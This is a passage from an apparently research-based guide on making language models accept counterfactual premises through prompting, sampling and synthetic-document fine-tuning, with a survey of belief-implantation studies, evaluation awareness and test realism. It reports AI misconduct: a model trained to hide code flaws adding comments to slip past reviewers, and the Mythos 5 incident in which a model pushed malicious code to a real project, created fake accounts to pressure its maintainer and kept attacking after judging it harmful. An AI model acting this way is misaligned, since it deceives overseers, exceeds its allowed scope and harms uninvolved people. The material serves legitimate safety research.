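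The order in which a user supplies evidence still matters in some current models. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, 2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time. After each result, they asked how probable a biological hypothesis was, such as that a drug suppresses a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. In four of the models, versions of Qwen3 and a system trained from it, the same result changed the estimate more when it came first. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2026) estimated conditional probabilities from models' internal activity. These probabilities were close to coherent overall, but swapping two joined statements changed them.

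These effects vary a great deal between models. If the model is as sensitive to order as Qwen3.5-27B was in *What Counts as Evidence?*, the economist should open with the seismologists' bulletin, her strongest evidence that the event is real. The bulletin also comes first chronologically.

Models may also respond too weakly to evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, they measured how much a speaker's stated taste for social observers raised the probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen instead of Shakespeare, and compared this with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. On a logarithmic scale, the models moved only 30 to 48 per cent as far as they should have. If the economist's model moved 48 per cent as far as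 it should, her combined factor of 2,000 would act like a factor of about 39, and the genuine share would be 3.6 per cent instead of 40.

The best argument for small steps is that the models in the same study updated by a smaller fraction of what the evidence warranted when the evidence was more surprising to them. If that holds for documents, several records that each follow naturally from the last would move a model further than one surprising announcement carrying the same total evidence. Nobody has tested this with documents, and Imran and colleagues leave the cause of the weak updating to future work.

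Two other findings count against a long series of steps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, playing repeated games, changed its beliefs by about the right amount at first but too little in later rounds. The last records in a long archive might therefore influence a model less than the first. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes belief entrenchment, in which a model's starting opinion predicts which way that opinion will move. An entrenched model that doubted the halt at the outset could treat each new record as another reason for doubt.

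Long contexts can also change a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after long tasks. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its positions on political questions after reading long political texts.

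The researchers then hid the sentences in the reading that were most relevant to each question, up to 200 at a time, but the shifts did not consistently shrink. Showing the models only those sentences didn't reproduce the full effect. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of the material caused most of the shift. This finding concerns opinions, which are easier to change than beliefs about whether an earthquake happened. Still, it suggests that a long, gradual history might make a model write as if the halt were real without giving it better reasons to think so.

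### Sampling bridging passages

The economist could have a base model propose several sequences of intermediate records between the earthquake and the halt, rather than writing them herself, and keep one that leads naturally to her chosen ending. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can do this. It extends several candidate texts in parallel, inserts the words the task requires, and multiplies each candidate's score by the probability the model gave those words. In the paper's example, the task requires the word "Glasgow" at a certain point. The model gives it a very low probability after "The year begins", so that candidate's score falls sharply and the software drops it.

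The economist's required sentence could be "The plants have now stood idle for two years." Suppose the model writes four passages that follow on from the notice to shareholders, and she measures the probability of the required sentence after each. The figures are invented.

| What happens in the passage | Probability of the required sentence | Chance of keeping the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The plants reopen after four months | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
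| Inspectors condemn two of the buildings | 0.002 | 20% |
| The power grid fails and new machines arrive late | 0.007 | 70% |
| The government rations water | 0.001 | 10% |

She then draws one passage at random, with chances proportional to the probabilities, a method called importance sampling. As the number of passages grows, the draw approaches what an ideal predictor would write if it knew the sentence was coming. The average of the four probabilities, 0.0025, estimates how likely the sentence was given the starting documents, though this estimate depends on the sentence's wording as well as on the event. Always keeping the top-scoring passage would be simpler, but it would favour passages that practically announce the ending, which real records seldom do.

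A second method, sequential Monte Carlo, makes the selection at several points along the way. After each stretch of text, the software drops weak candidates and copies strong ones, so it doesn't waste effort on histories in which the plants have already reopened. By the chain rule, sampling complete histories until one contains the earthquake, the damage and the halt takes about 1,000 attempts on average (50 × 2 × 10). Sampling one step at a time takes about 50 attempts to get the earthquake, 2 more to get the damage and another 10 to get the halt, or 62 in total. The history is just as improbable, but finding it through intermediate steps takes far fewer attempts.

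With these methods, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters matched and sometimes beat much larger models, including GPT-4o and o1, at writing under strict constraints. Grand and colleagues did not test whether the selected text makes a model believe an event happened, and a high score does not guarantee that it does. For example, a passage can make the required sentence likely by turning into a thriller, where ruined factories are common. The economist can reduce this risk by requiring a sentence that belongs in a trade journal, such as one giving contract prices after two years without deliveries, and by discarding any passage that no longer reads like a record.

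## Training on synthetic documents instead of prompting

The economist's documents influence the model only while they are in the prompt, and an assistant model can detect that they were supplied there. She could instead change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. If those texts were written as though the earthquake had happened, the model might learn about the halt much as it learned about real events, and she could ask for the review without supplying any documents.

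### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning as a second way to impose a condition. A prompt can only fix particular tokens, so it can't express a condition such as "a text that contains a legal game of chess". A reward can. In reinforcement learning, developers score each text *x* that the model writes with a reward *r*(*x*), and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. They often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, the new probabilities are

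new p(x) ∝ old p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponential term as the likelihood. Suppose the old model mentions a two-year halt in 1 of every 1,000 reviews of the chip industry, and a review gets a reward of 7β if it mentions the halt and zero otherwise. Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the odds of a mention go from 1 : 999 to 1,097 : 999, so slightly more than half of the reviews now mention the halt. A prompt is the extreme case, equivalent to an enormous reward for having certain tokens in certain places.

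The equivalence is limited in practice. Developers can only reward a text after the model has written it, so training on a very rare condition would take far too many attempts. We can also work out from the formula which texts become more probable, but not what the model infers from the change. If developers reward cheerful texts, the model might infer that people are kinder than it had thought, or that the law now forbids gloomy writing, and these inferences lead to different predictions on other subjects.

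Synthetic document fine-tuning, the method researchers mostly use to implant facts, is even further from the formula. The model learns to predict the next token of manufactured texts, exactly as it did with real ones. If this training ran to its optimum, the model would write nothing but such texts. It keeps its old knowledge because the training is short. The method is therefore better understood as continuing the original training with an edited collection of documents.

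### The procedure

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which extends earlier work at Anthropic. For the earthquake, it would work as follows.

1. Write a detailed description of the altered world, covering the earthquake, the damage, the restart and the effects on prices.
2. Reduce it to key facts, such as "Taiwan's advanced chip plants stood idle for two years."
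3. For each fact, have a language model list the types of document that would mention it, such as shareholder notices, textbooks and repair forums.
4. Turn each type into specific ideas, for example a forum thread about a games console that nobody can buy.
5. Draft several documents for each idea, giving the writing model the full description every time.
6. Have a model criticise and revise each draft, mainly to remove contradictions with the description.
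7. Fine-tune the target model on the results as if they were ordinary training documents.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, or about 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sutradhar and Roger varied their documents systematically. For each fact, they combined 18 document types with six writing styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, which gives 1,296 possible combinations. In a final pass, they removed placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the truth.

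### Training compared with prompting

Wang and colleagues treat a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. In their strictest test, the model reads descriptions of the true world and the false world and reasons about which is more likely. Scores on this test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the true law when it read both descriptions.

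Slocum and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They tested 24 false claims on an assistant model, Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts, training on documents, and direct edits to the stored association between two concepts. The direct edits performed poorly throughout, partly because they suit single associations better than a whole story. The table compares the other two methods.

| Test | Best prompt | Synthetic documents |
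|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks that depend on the claim | Uses the claim, unless it is egregious | Uses the claim, unless it is egregious |
| Estimates several steps removed from it | Mostly uses the claim | Mostly uses the claim |
| Told that it was trained on a falsehood and should reason from first principles | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| Asked to find the error in a text stating the claim | Often finds it | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible claims |
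| Four turns of debate with a second model | Often gives the claim up | Usually defends it, except for some egregious claims |

Indirect questions therefore don't reveal a difference between training on synthetic documents and prompting. The two methods differ only when something in the conversation casts doubt on the premise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a system prompt also matched or beat training for the more plausible claims, and fell well behind only for the egregious ones.

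### Longer reasoning and larger models

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. They asked it for more steps, deeper analysis or the equivalent of a full working day of thought, and told it to look for contradictions. None of these prompts consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model switched between the implanted claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one transcript it recalled that people usually bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

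This is encouraging for anyone who wants the belief to last, but current models can reason at far greater length. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training may not yet have taught models to question their own beliefs. Later models might question them routinely.

In families of open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims as much as smaller ones or more, and GPT-4.1 also showed strong belief. Sutradhar and Roger worry that belief will weaken in more capable models, because these have firmer prior knowledge and may be better at noticing conflicts with it. Neither team tested a leading model of late 2026.

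Only one experiment has tested whether a model's knowledge of the technique weakens its effect. Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post by Wang and colleagues, with the specific false claims removed, and then implanted those claims as usual. The model believed them just as much as without the earlier training.

Wang and colleagues tried other kinds of pressure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither asking the questions in other languages nor training the model further on mathematics had much effect. When they put a description of the true world in the prompt, the model switched to the true option in multiple-choice questions but kept much of the false belief in its longer answers. They did not test the effect of repeatedly giving a model contrary evidence over weeks of use.

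### Evidence from internal activity

A model could learn to speak as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues checked for this with the stricter kind of classifier that could detect most prompted claims. It also detected most of the claims they had implanted through documents, but it detected none of those dated after the training cutoff and only two of the five about events before it.

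Style may explain part of this. One classifier relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than normal web pages. Writers of such documents should probably describe events without expressing surprise.

Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, which translates activity in the middle of the network into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations while the model answered. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false statement in the prompt raised the count well above normal. In models trained on documents about that statement, the count was no higher than for true facts.

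These measures don't capture a single quantity called belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the core problem because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how far these tendencies can diverge. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in users' code and trained it to believe that human reviewers skip any code under a comment saying to ignore it. The model sometimes added such comments, which would have helped reviewers catch it. Yet when it compared the true and false descriptions, it almost always recognised the claim as false. Stating the claim in the system prompt also worked, so training was unnecessary in this case.

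### Which documents work

When training on synthetic documents, consistency matters much more than realism, although the advice for prompts was to make every document look genuine. Slocum and colleagues began with poor drafts that contradicted the description, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders instead of names. They then had a model correct one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly increased belief substantially, while making the texts more realistic had little effect.

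Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Their revised documents matched the description more closely and implanted the claims better, but read as less realistic. They later found that a bug had exaggerated the benefit of revision. The model had written the first drafts without the description, and once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

Citing credible sources made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models believed the claims equally. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests. An economist who would spend hours choosing the right trade journal for a prompt can use that time to check facts when writing training documents.

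Most surprisingly, labelling the documents as false lowered belief only in the egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice listed the false parts. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims.

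This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model weighs explanations for each text. Such a notice makes deliberate imitation almost certain, so the text below it would give an ideal predictor no evidence about the world. Models seem to learn a document's content in training without first inferring where the document came from. The possibility of imitation limits how believable a prompt can be, but that limit may not apply to training, at least for plausible claims.

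However, when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true, it did not treat them as true once the instruction was removed. They suspect that the training changed only how the model plays a role. The economist should therefore keep any text framed as a scenario exercise out of her collection.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the collection at 40,000 documents and changing how many different instructions they used to generate it. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. The models answered direct questions about equally well at both extremes, but varied documents made them much better at working out consequences. A review of an industry's recovery consists largely of consequences, so she needs car makers' accounts and repair forums as well as reports about the plants.

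The number of documents needed depends on how plausible the claim is. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents kept increasing belief in egregious claims. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set many times worked almost as well. For the claim about code comments, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same reduced belief from 80 to 50 per cent. For the economist's earthquake, a few thousand documents might be enough.

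Synthetic documents can also replace real ones in training. Wang and colleagues collected real news about events after a model's cutoff, then trained one model on the news and another on synthetic documents of the same total length. The model trained on synthetic documents learned about the events roughly as well as the one trained on news, and sometimes better.

### Failures that training adds

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, training affects every answer a model gives. Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support at the US drug regulator. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. A model trained only on documents about the earthquake might mention it in a recipe.

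Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by putting a fixed tag before each synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model still learns the content but raises the subject mostly after the tag. These methods only partly solve the problem, and they can weaken the model's belief in the content. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such mitigations also affect the belief scores.

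The opposite failure is common too. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from Apollo Research, describes models that recalled an implanted fact when asked but didn't use it while working on a task. The researchers had more success after dropping the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. Writing documents about the task itself also helped. For example, a model that had learned a general rule about defensive programming might not apply it to a particular programming language, so they would write documents about that language. The economist has to choose between a model that mentions the earthquake too often and one that may leave it out when writing about phone prices.

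Their notes list other practical problems. Their synthetic texts contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times before they supplied random names and a list of things to avoid. Between 2 and 10 per cent of replies from one model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish, apparently because it had lost the ability to end an answer. This rarely happened with Kimi K2.5. Some of their models also did worse on standard capability tests. Wang and colleagues found little loss of capability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B but a large one in GPT-4o-mini, which they attribute to the way OpenAI's service required them to train it.

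Training can also change beliefs that should have stayed the same. A forum post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, compares two small models. The 3-billion-parameter model updated related beliefs to fit the new one, as it should, but also changed unrelated beliefs that served as a control. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly left the control beliefs alone but did not always update the related ones.

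Training may also weaken a model's general ability to tell fact from fiction. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, were real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact were much worse at telling them apart than the original model. This is a drawback for anyone who uses training to stop a model from mistaking the world she describes for fiction.

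A model trained on synthetic documents may still hold its old knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make models forget information often left it in the weights, where a little further training could recover it. They also warn that, in the longer term, models that come to expect developers to implant false beliefs may trust true statements less, since any surprising claim could be one their developers planted. They recommend telling a widely used model that it has had such training, even without naming the false facts.

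### Removing the contrary evidence

Developers could also remove training data that makes the condition look impossible. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests removing everything that makes a hidden, manipulative AI seem likely. The model would then start with lower odds of such an AI, and users could safely impose less probable conditions. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that the model would also become less capable, so the research it predicted might be useless. They did not test the idea.

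The economist's earthquake lies in the future, so she has nothing to remove from the training data. If she set it in 2023 instead, the developers would have to remove reports of chip production in 2024, along with phone launches, car makers' accounts, trade statistics and a student's complaint about a new laptop. Removing these texts would also remove most of what a model knows about the industry. The developers would then have to train the model again from the beginning, whereas synthetic documents can change a finished one.

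A model might also detect filtering. Filters are part of the process that Hubinger and colleagues compare to a camera, so modelling them can help a predictor. Newspapers would cover a real two-year halt heavily, while filtering would leave the training data without that coverage. If the chance of such an absence is 1 in a million after a real halt and 1 in 2 after filtering, the absence is 500,000 times as likely under filtering. Adding synthetic documents about the halt would fill the gap, but a model might still detect that other documents never mention the halt in passing.

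A model that has learned the filter predicts texts that would have passed it, which is especially bad for Lucassen and Hubinger's purpose. Removing texts about manipulative AI could teach the model that such an AI is unlikely, or only that texts never mention one. In the second case, the model could predict research from a world manipulated by an AI that nobody mentions, and the user would lose a warning sign without being any safer.

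### When training is worth its cost

For a single review, a prompt suits the economist better than training. It is easy to change, and prompts worked as well as training on the more plausible claims as long as nobody challenged them. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, combining prompting with training did not reliably help, and it made models less likely to accept egregious claims.

Training on synthetic documents is worthwhile when the model has to keep accepting a premise under questioning, or must not see where the premise came from. For example, a researcher may want to watch a model act on a false belief over many conversations. Training is most useful for claims that contradict the model's knowledge but not basic facts about the world, because the model tends to abandon such claims under pressure if they come from a prompt, but usually keeps them if it was trained on documents.

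The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept any tagged fact needs only one training run, rather than one for every condition, which may reduce the total training required. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so these figures may overstate how well the method works. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag improved some results further, but it may only have taught the model not to reveal its source. In early trials on tests of harmful behaviour, the tag did not clearly beat an ordinary system prompt.

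If the economist decides to train the model, Højmark and Scheurer suggest starting with about five documents, reading them closely and correcting the description before generating the rest. They recommend talking to the trained model to find out what it has learned.

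## Checking whether the model accepts the condition as real

One convincing review is weak evidence that the model accepts the condition as real, whether the economist prompts the model or trains it. Even if the model treats a prompt as a scenario exercise nine times in ten, it will still write a convincing review now and then, and she might see that one first. She needs to sample many outputs and compare them with what the model writes when the premise is easy to believe.

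The routine below works on a base model, or on an assistant model that can continue a text. Researchers use its checks in other settings, but there seems to be no published test of the whole routine. All its numbers are illustrative.

### Sampling and sorting

The economist draws 200 continuations of the same prompt. Each is several hundred words long, because the opening of a thriller can read like a report. The software should sample each token from the model's predicted probabilities, because always taking the most probable one would produce the same text 200 times. She then sorts the continuations by the kind of world and source they imply. She should choose the categories before reading, and ideally give the sorting to someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which text.

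She also needs a control with a likely condition. She copies her archive with the same dates, outlets and layout, but changes the story so that a moderate earthquake stops the plants for three days. Almost everything in this version is easy to believe, so its failures show the effect of the format alone.

| What the continuation turns out to be | Two-year halt | Three-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| A review written after the halt | 104 | 150 |
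| A scenario exercise | 38 | 5 |
| A prompt, with further instructions | 26 | 25 |
| A review whose author lives in 2026 | 20 | 18 |
| A thriller | 12 | 2 |

Further instructions and wrong dates appear about equally often in both columns, so they come from the archive and its future dates, and more evidence for the earthquake wouldn't reduce them. Exercises and thrillers appear mostly with the two-year halt, so they reflect the low probability the model assigns to that halt.

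Small differences in the measured share are not reliable evidence, because with 200 continuations a measured share of 50 per cent could be off by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and with 20 continuations by about 22.

Sorting the continuations cannot detect deliberate imitation, because a good forgery of a review reads like a real one. With the earlier odds of 2,000 : 999 : 2,000, about 80 per cent of the continuations would look right, but half of those would be predictions of an imitator's text.

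### Source lines and labels

The economist can also test the model's inference more directly by adding the beginning of a line after the trade report, such as "First published in", and letting the model finish it. The name of a trade journal suggests that the model is treating the report as real, while the name of a short-story collection suggests that it is treating it as fiction. She can do the same with "By" and "Date of publication:". Hubinger and colleagues treat the time when a text was collected as another hidden fact that the model has to estimate, and the date line shows that estimate. She still has to check the verbs in the review, since a model can give one year in the date line and write as though it were another.

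A model trained with source tags already has a line of this kind. For other models, the added words are themselves evidence about the kind of document. "First published in" is more common in books than on news sites, so it could push the model towards fiction. She should therefore add the same line to the control and look only at the difference between the two results.

She can do a similar check with a label by ending the prompt with "Category:" and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "fiction" and "news". Many interfaces report the natural logarithm of each probability. If "fiction" gets −1.2 and "news" gets −2.7, the difference is 1.5, so "fiction" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable. If "fiction" is already 3 times as probable in the control, the two-year halt has raised the odds of fiction only by a factor of 1.5. The rest comes from the format or from how common the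 two words are.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use this kind of comparison to make safety tests more convincing. In one version of their method, a model reads part of a conversation and answers A if it comes from a test or D if it comes from real use. The researchers measure the probabilities of the two letters and keep the draft of the next message that makes D most probable. Showing the model two drafts and asking which looks more genuine worked about as well, and it doesn't require access to probabilities.

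The economist should ask the model several questions about whether the condition is real, because its answer can depend on the wording. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models in 20 different ways whether a conversation came from a test. GPT-5.4 classed 5 per cent or fewer of the conversations from two standard tests as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89 per cent when asked where they had come from. Some of the economist's questions should leave out any mention of fiction and ask, for example, whether the people in the text would suffer if a figure were wrong.

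### Removing one element at a time

Even if the checks go well, the economist still doesn't know which parts of her prompt are responsible. To measure one part's contribution, she can remove it, draw 200 new continuations and compare the odds that a continuation reads as a review with and without that part. For example, if 80 per cent of continuations read as reviews with the full prompt (odds of 4 to 1) and 50 per cent do so without the intermediate records (odds of 1 to 1), the records multiply the odds by 4.

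This lets her replace the factors she has only assumed so far. If her assumptions were right, she would see roughly the following.

| Part removed | Continuations that read as reviews | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| Academic title | 62% | 2.5 |
| Intermediate records | 50% | 4 |
| Bulletin and notice | 44% | 5 |
| Dates, addresses and bylines | 29% | 10 |

With 200 continuations on each side, a measured factor of 4 could reflect a true factor anywhere from about 2.6 to 6.2, so she couldn't tell whether the records matter more or less than the bulletin and notice.

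Overlap between the parts can also mislead her. If the outlet's name and web address give the model the same information, removing only one changes little, and she might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both would show their effect. Some deletions also create new faults. Without the notice to shareholders, for example, the trade report refers to a halt that no earlier document announced, and that gap would cause part of the drop.

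### Symptoms and repairs

The failed continuations usually suggest what to change. This table lists the most probable causes, and the control helps confirm them.

| Symptom | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A character appears, or the prose builds suspense | The documents contain drama or eyewitness detail, as fiction does | Cut the drama and add routine records |
| "Today" means the present, and the newest chips are those of 2026 | A few dates don't outweigh the training data | Date every document and put 2027 and 2028 in the past tense |
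| Further instructions appear, such as a word limit | The set looks like something a user put together for a model | Set it in an archive page that also lists unrelated items |
| The byline names an AI | The wording resembles a chatbot's | Rewrite the text from notices that people wrote after real earthquakes |
| The text explains the event away as a drill, or shortens the halt to six weeks | The evidence is too weak for so unlikely a condition, or two documents conflict | Check the timeline, then add an independent source or broaden the condition |
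| The review is mostly about a blockade | The model has inferred a more common cause | Put the earthquake bulletin first |

In the example, the economist would start with the 26 continuations that contain instructions. She would put the documents into an archive page, between a port authority's tender and a report on bicycle exports, and rerun both prompts. If the count falls to about 8 for each prompt, the repair has worked. She would then add an inspection notice to reduce the 38 scenario exercises. She should make one change at a time, because a repair for one symptom can cause another. For example, if the inspector describes the ruined building too vividly, some of the exercises might become thrillers.

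Revising the prompt repeatedly and keeping the best-scoring version also inflates the result. Suppose she tests 20 versions on 200 continuations each, and all of them would give reviews 50 per cent of the time in the long run. The best of the 20 would still score about 57 per cent by luck. She should therefore draw a fresh set of continuations for the final version and report only that score.

### How well assistant models recognise tests

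Most of the experimental evidence comes from safety tests of assistant models. Researchers invent a situation, such as a company asking the model to hide a fault, and want the model to treat it as real. The main alternative is that the model recognizes the situation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues describe the first dedicated measurement of how well models tell tests from real use. In that 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 conversations and records of AI agents at work, taken from 61 sources, and asked which came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agent records.

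Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer records, of which 413 came from tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest score. Li and colleagues chose the best questions separately for each model, because using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

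A question that mentions tests may make a model more suspicious of everything, which is a problem for the economist too. The score Li and colleagues chose deals with part of this problem. If the question raises suspicion equally for tests and real conversations, their ranking stays the same and so does the score. If it raises suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations, the score changes, and Li and colleagues had no way of measuring that.

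The choice of comparison texts also matters. Every judge model Li and colleagues used rated conversations as more like real use when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's part. Which model wrote that part accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in judgements, and the effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The economist should therefore compare her archive with genuine archives of the same genres, because a comparison with real text of other kinds would partly measure differences in style.

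### What makes an invented situation more convincing

Many of these tests use Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the environment, including the results of any software the tested model runs. To measure how convincing Petri conversations are, researchers show a judge model one of them alongside a real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the Petri conversation, and it would be 50 per cent if the judge could not tell the two apart.

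Real materials make a simulated condition much more believable. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the simulating model system prompts, tool descriptions and code from actual use. In tests for cheating on programming tasks, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The tested model cheated about as often as before.

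Improving the wording of single messages helps less. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a tool for writing lifelike prompts improved the first user message but not the conversation as a whole. Structure and the course of events seem to matter more. A scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lists typical faults in tool output: heavy-handed results, suspiciously convenient information, and formatting that a real system wouldn't produce. The economist's documents can have all of these faults, for instance if her earthquake bulletin ends by predicting a chip shortage.

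Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each move the simulating model was about to make. The simulating model revised the move, and the copy picked whichever version looked more like real use. Win rates rose with four of these chains in parallel and two revisions in each.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
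| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In trials on Sonnet 4.6, revising drafts helped much more than generating extra drafts and choosing the best. An economist with a limited budget should therefore revise one set of documents several times instead of writing eight sets.

As the tests were revised, they drifted away from what they were meant to test. The drift was largest for GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to the assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 mentioned the purpose of the test in its criticisms only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. An economist who keeps asking a model to make her archive more believable could end up with a shorter halt or a milder earthquake than she intended, so she should check each revision against her notes.

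Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested models inside the real software that programmers use them in, such as Claude Code. On programming scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Combining the real software with criticism and revision raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9 per cent.

To tell whether the task or the setting seems odd, researchers use a control much like the three-day halt. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the simulating model recreate a real, harmless conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues did the same with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Neither of their methods alone reached a win rate of 20 per cent on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, even though the requests were genuine, so the simulated surroundings were revealing the tests.

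*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids much of the simulation by starting from a real session and simulating only what follows. It compares the realism of the original session with that of the continuation, so any gap comes from the simulated part. The economist could similarly start with a genuine archive of bulletins and notices and write only the last few documents herself.

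Realism also changes what a test finds. In the ordinary tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests. In the more realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work, and the model often went along with it after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 did better in the realistic tests, because its worst results had come from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, that the realistic scenarios no longer provoked.

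### When a model knows the facts and acts otherwise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met the opposite problem in July 2026, when a model treated something real as simulated. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the internet connection on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to an uninvolved software project and made fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model had described the maintainer, a real person, as simulated.

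In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence would correct the mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

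After about four additions of evidence about the world, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in cases where they answered that real people would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

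Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds across the models. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. In about 12 per cent of answers, the reason was that the clock showed 2026, although Mythos 5 had gone into use in June 2026. Occasionally the model argued that agreement on the date among several independent sources was a sign of a well-made simulation, but the researchers point out that such agreement is evidence against a simulation.

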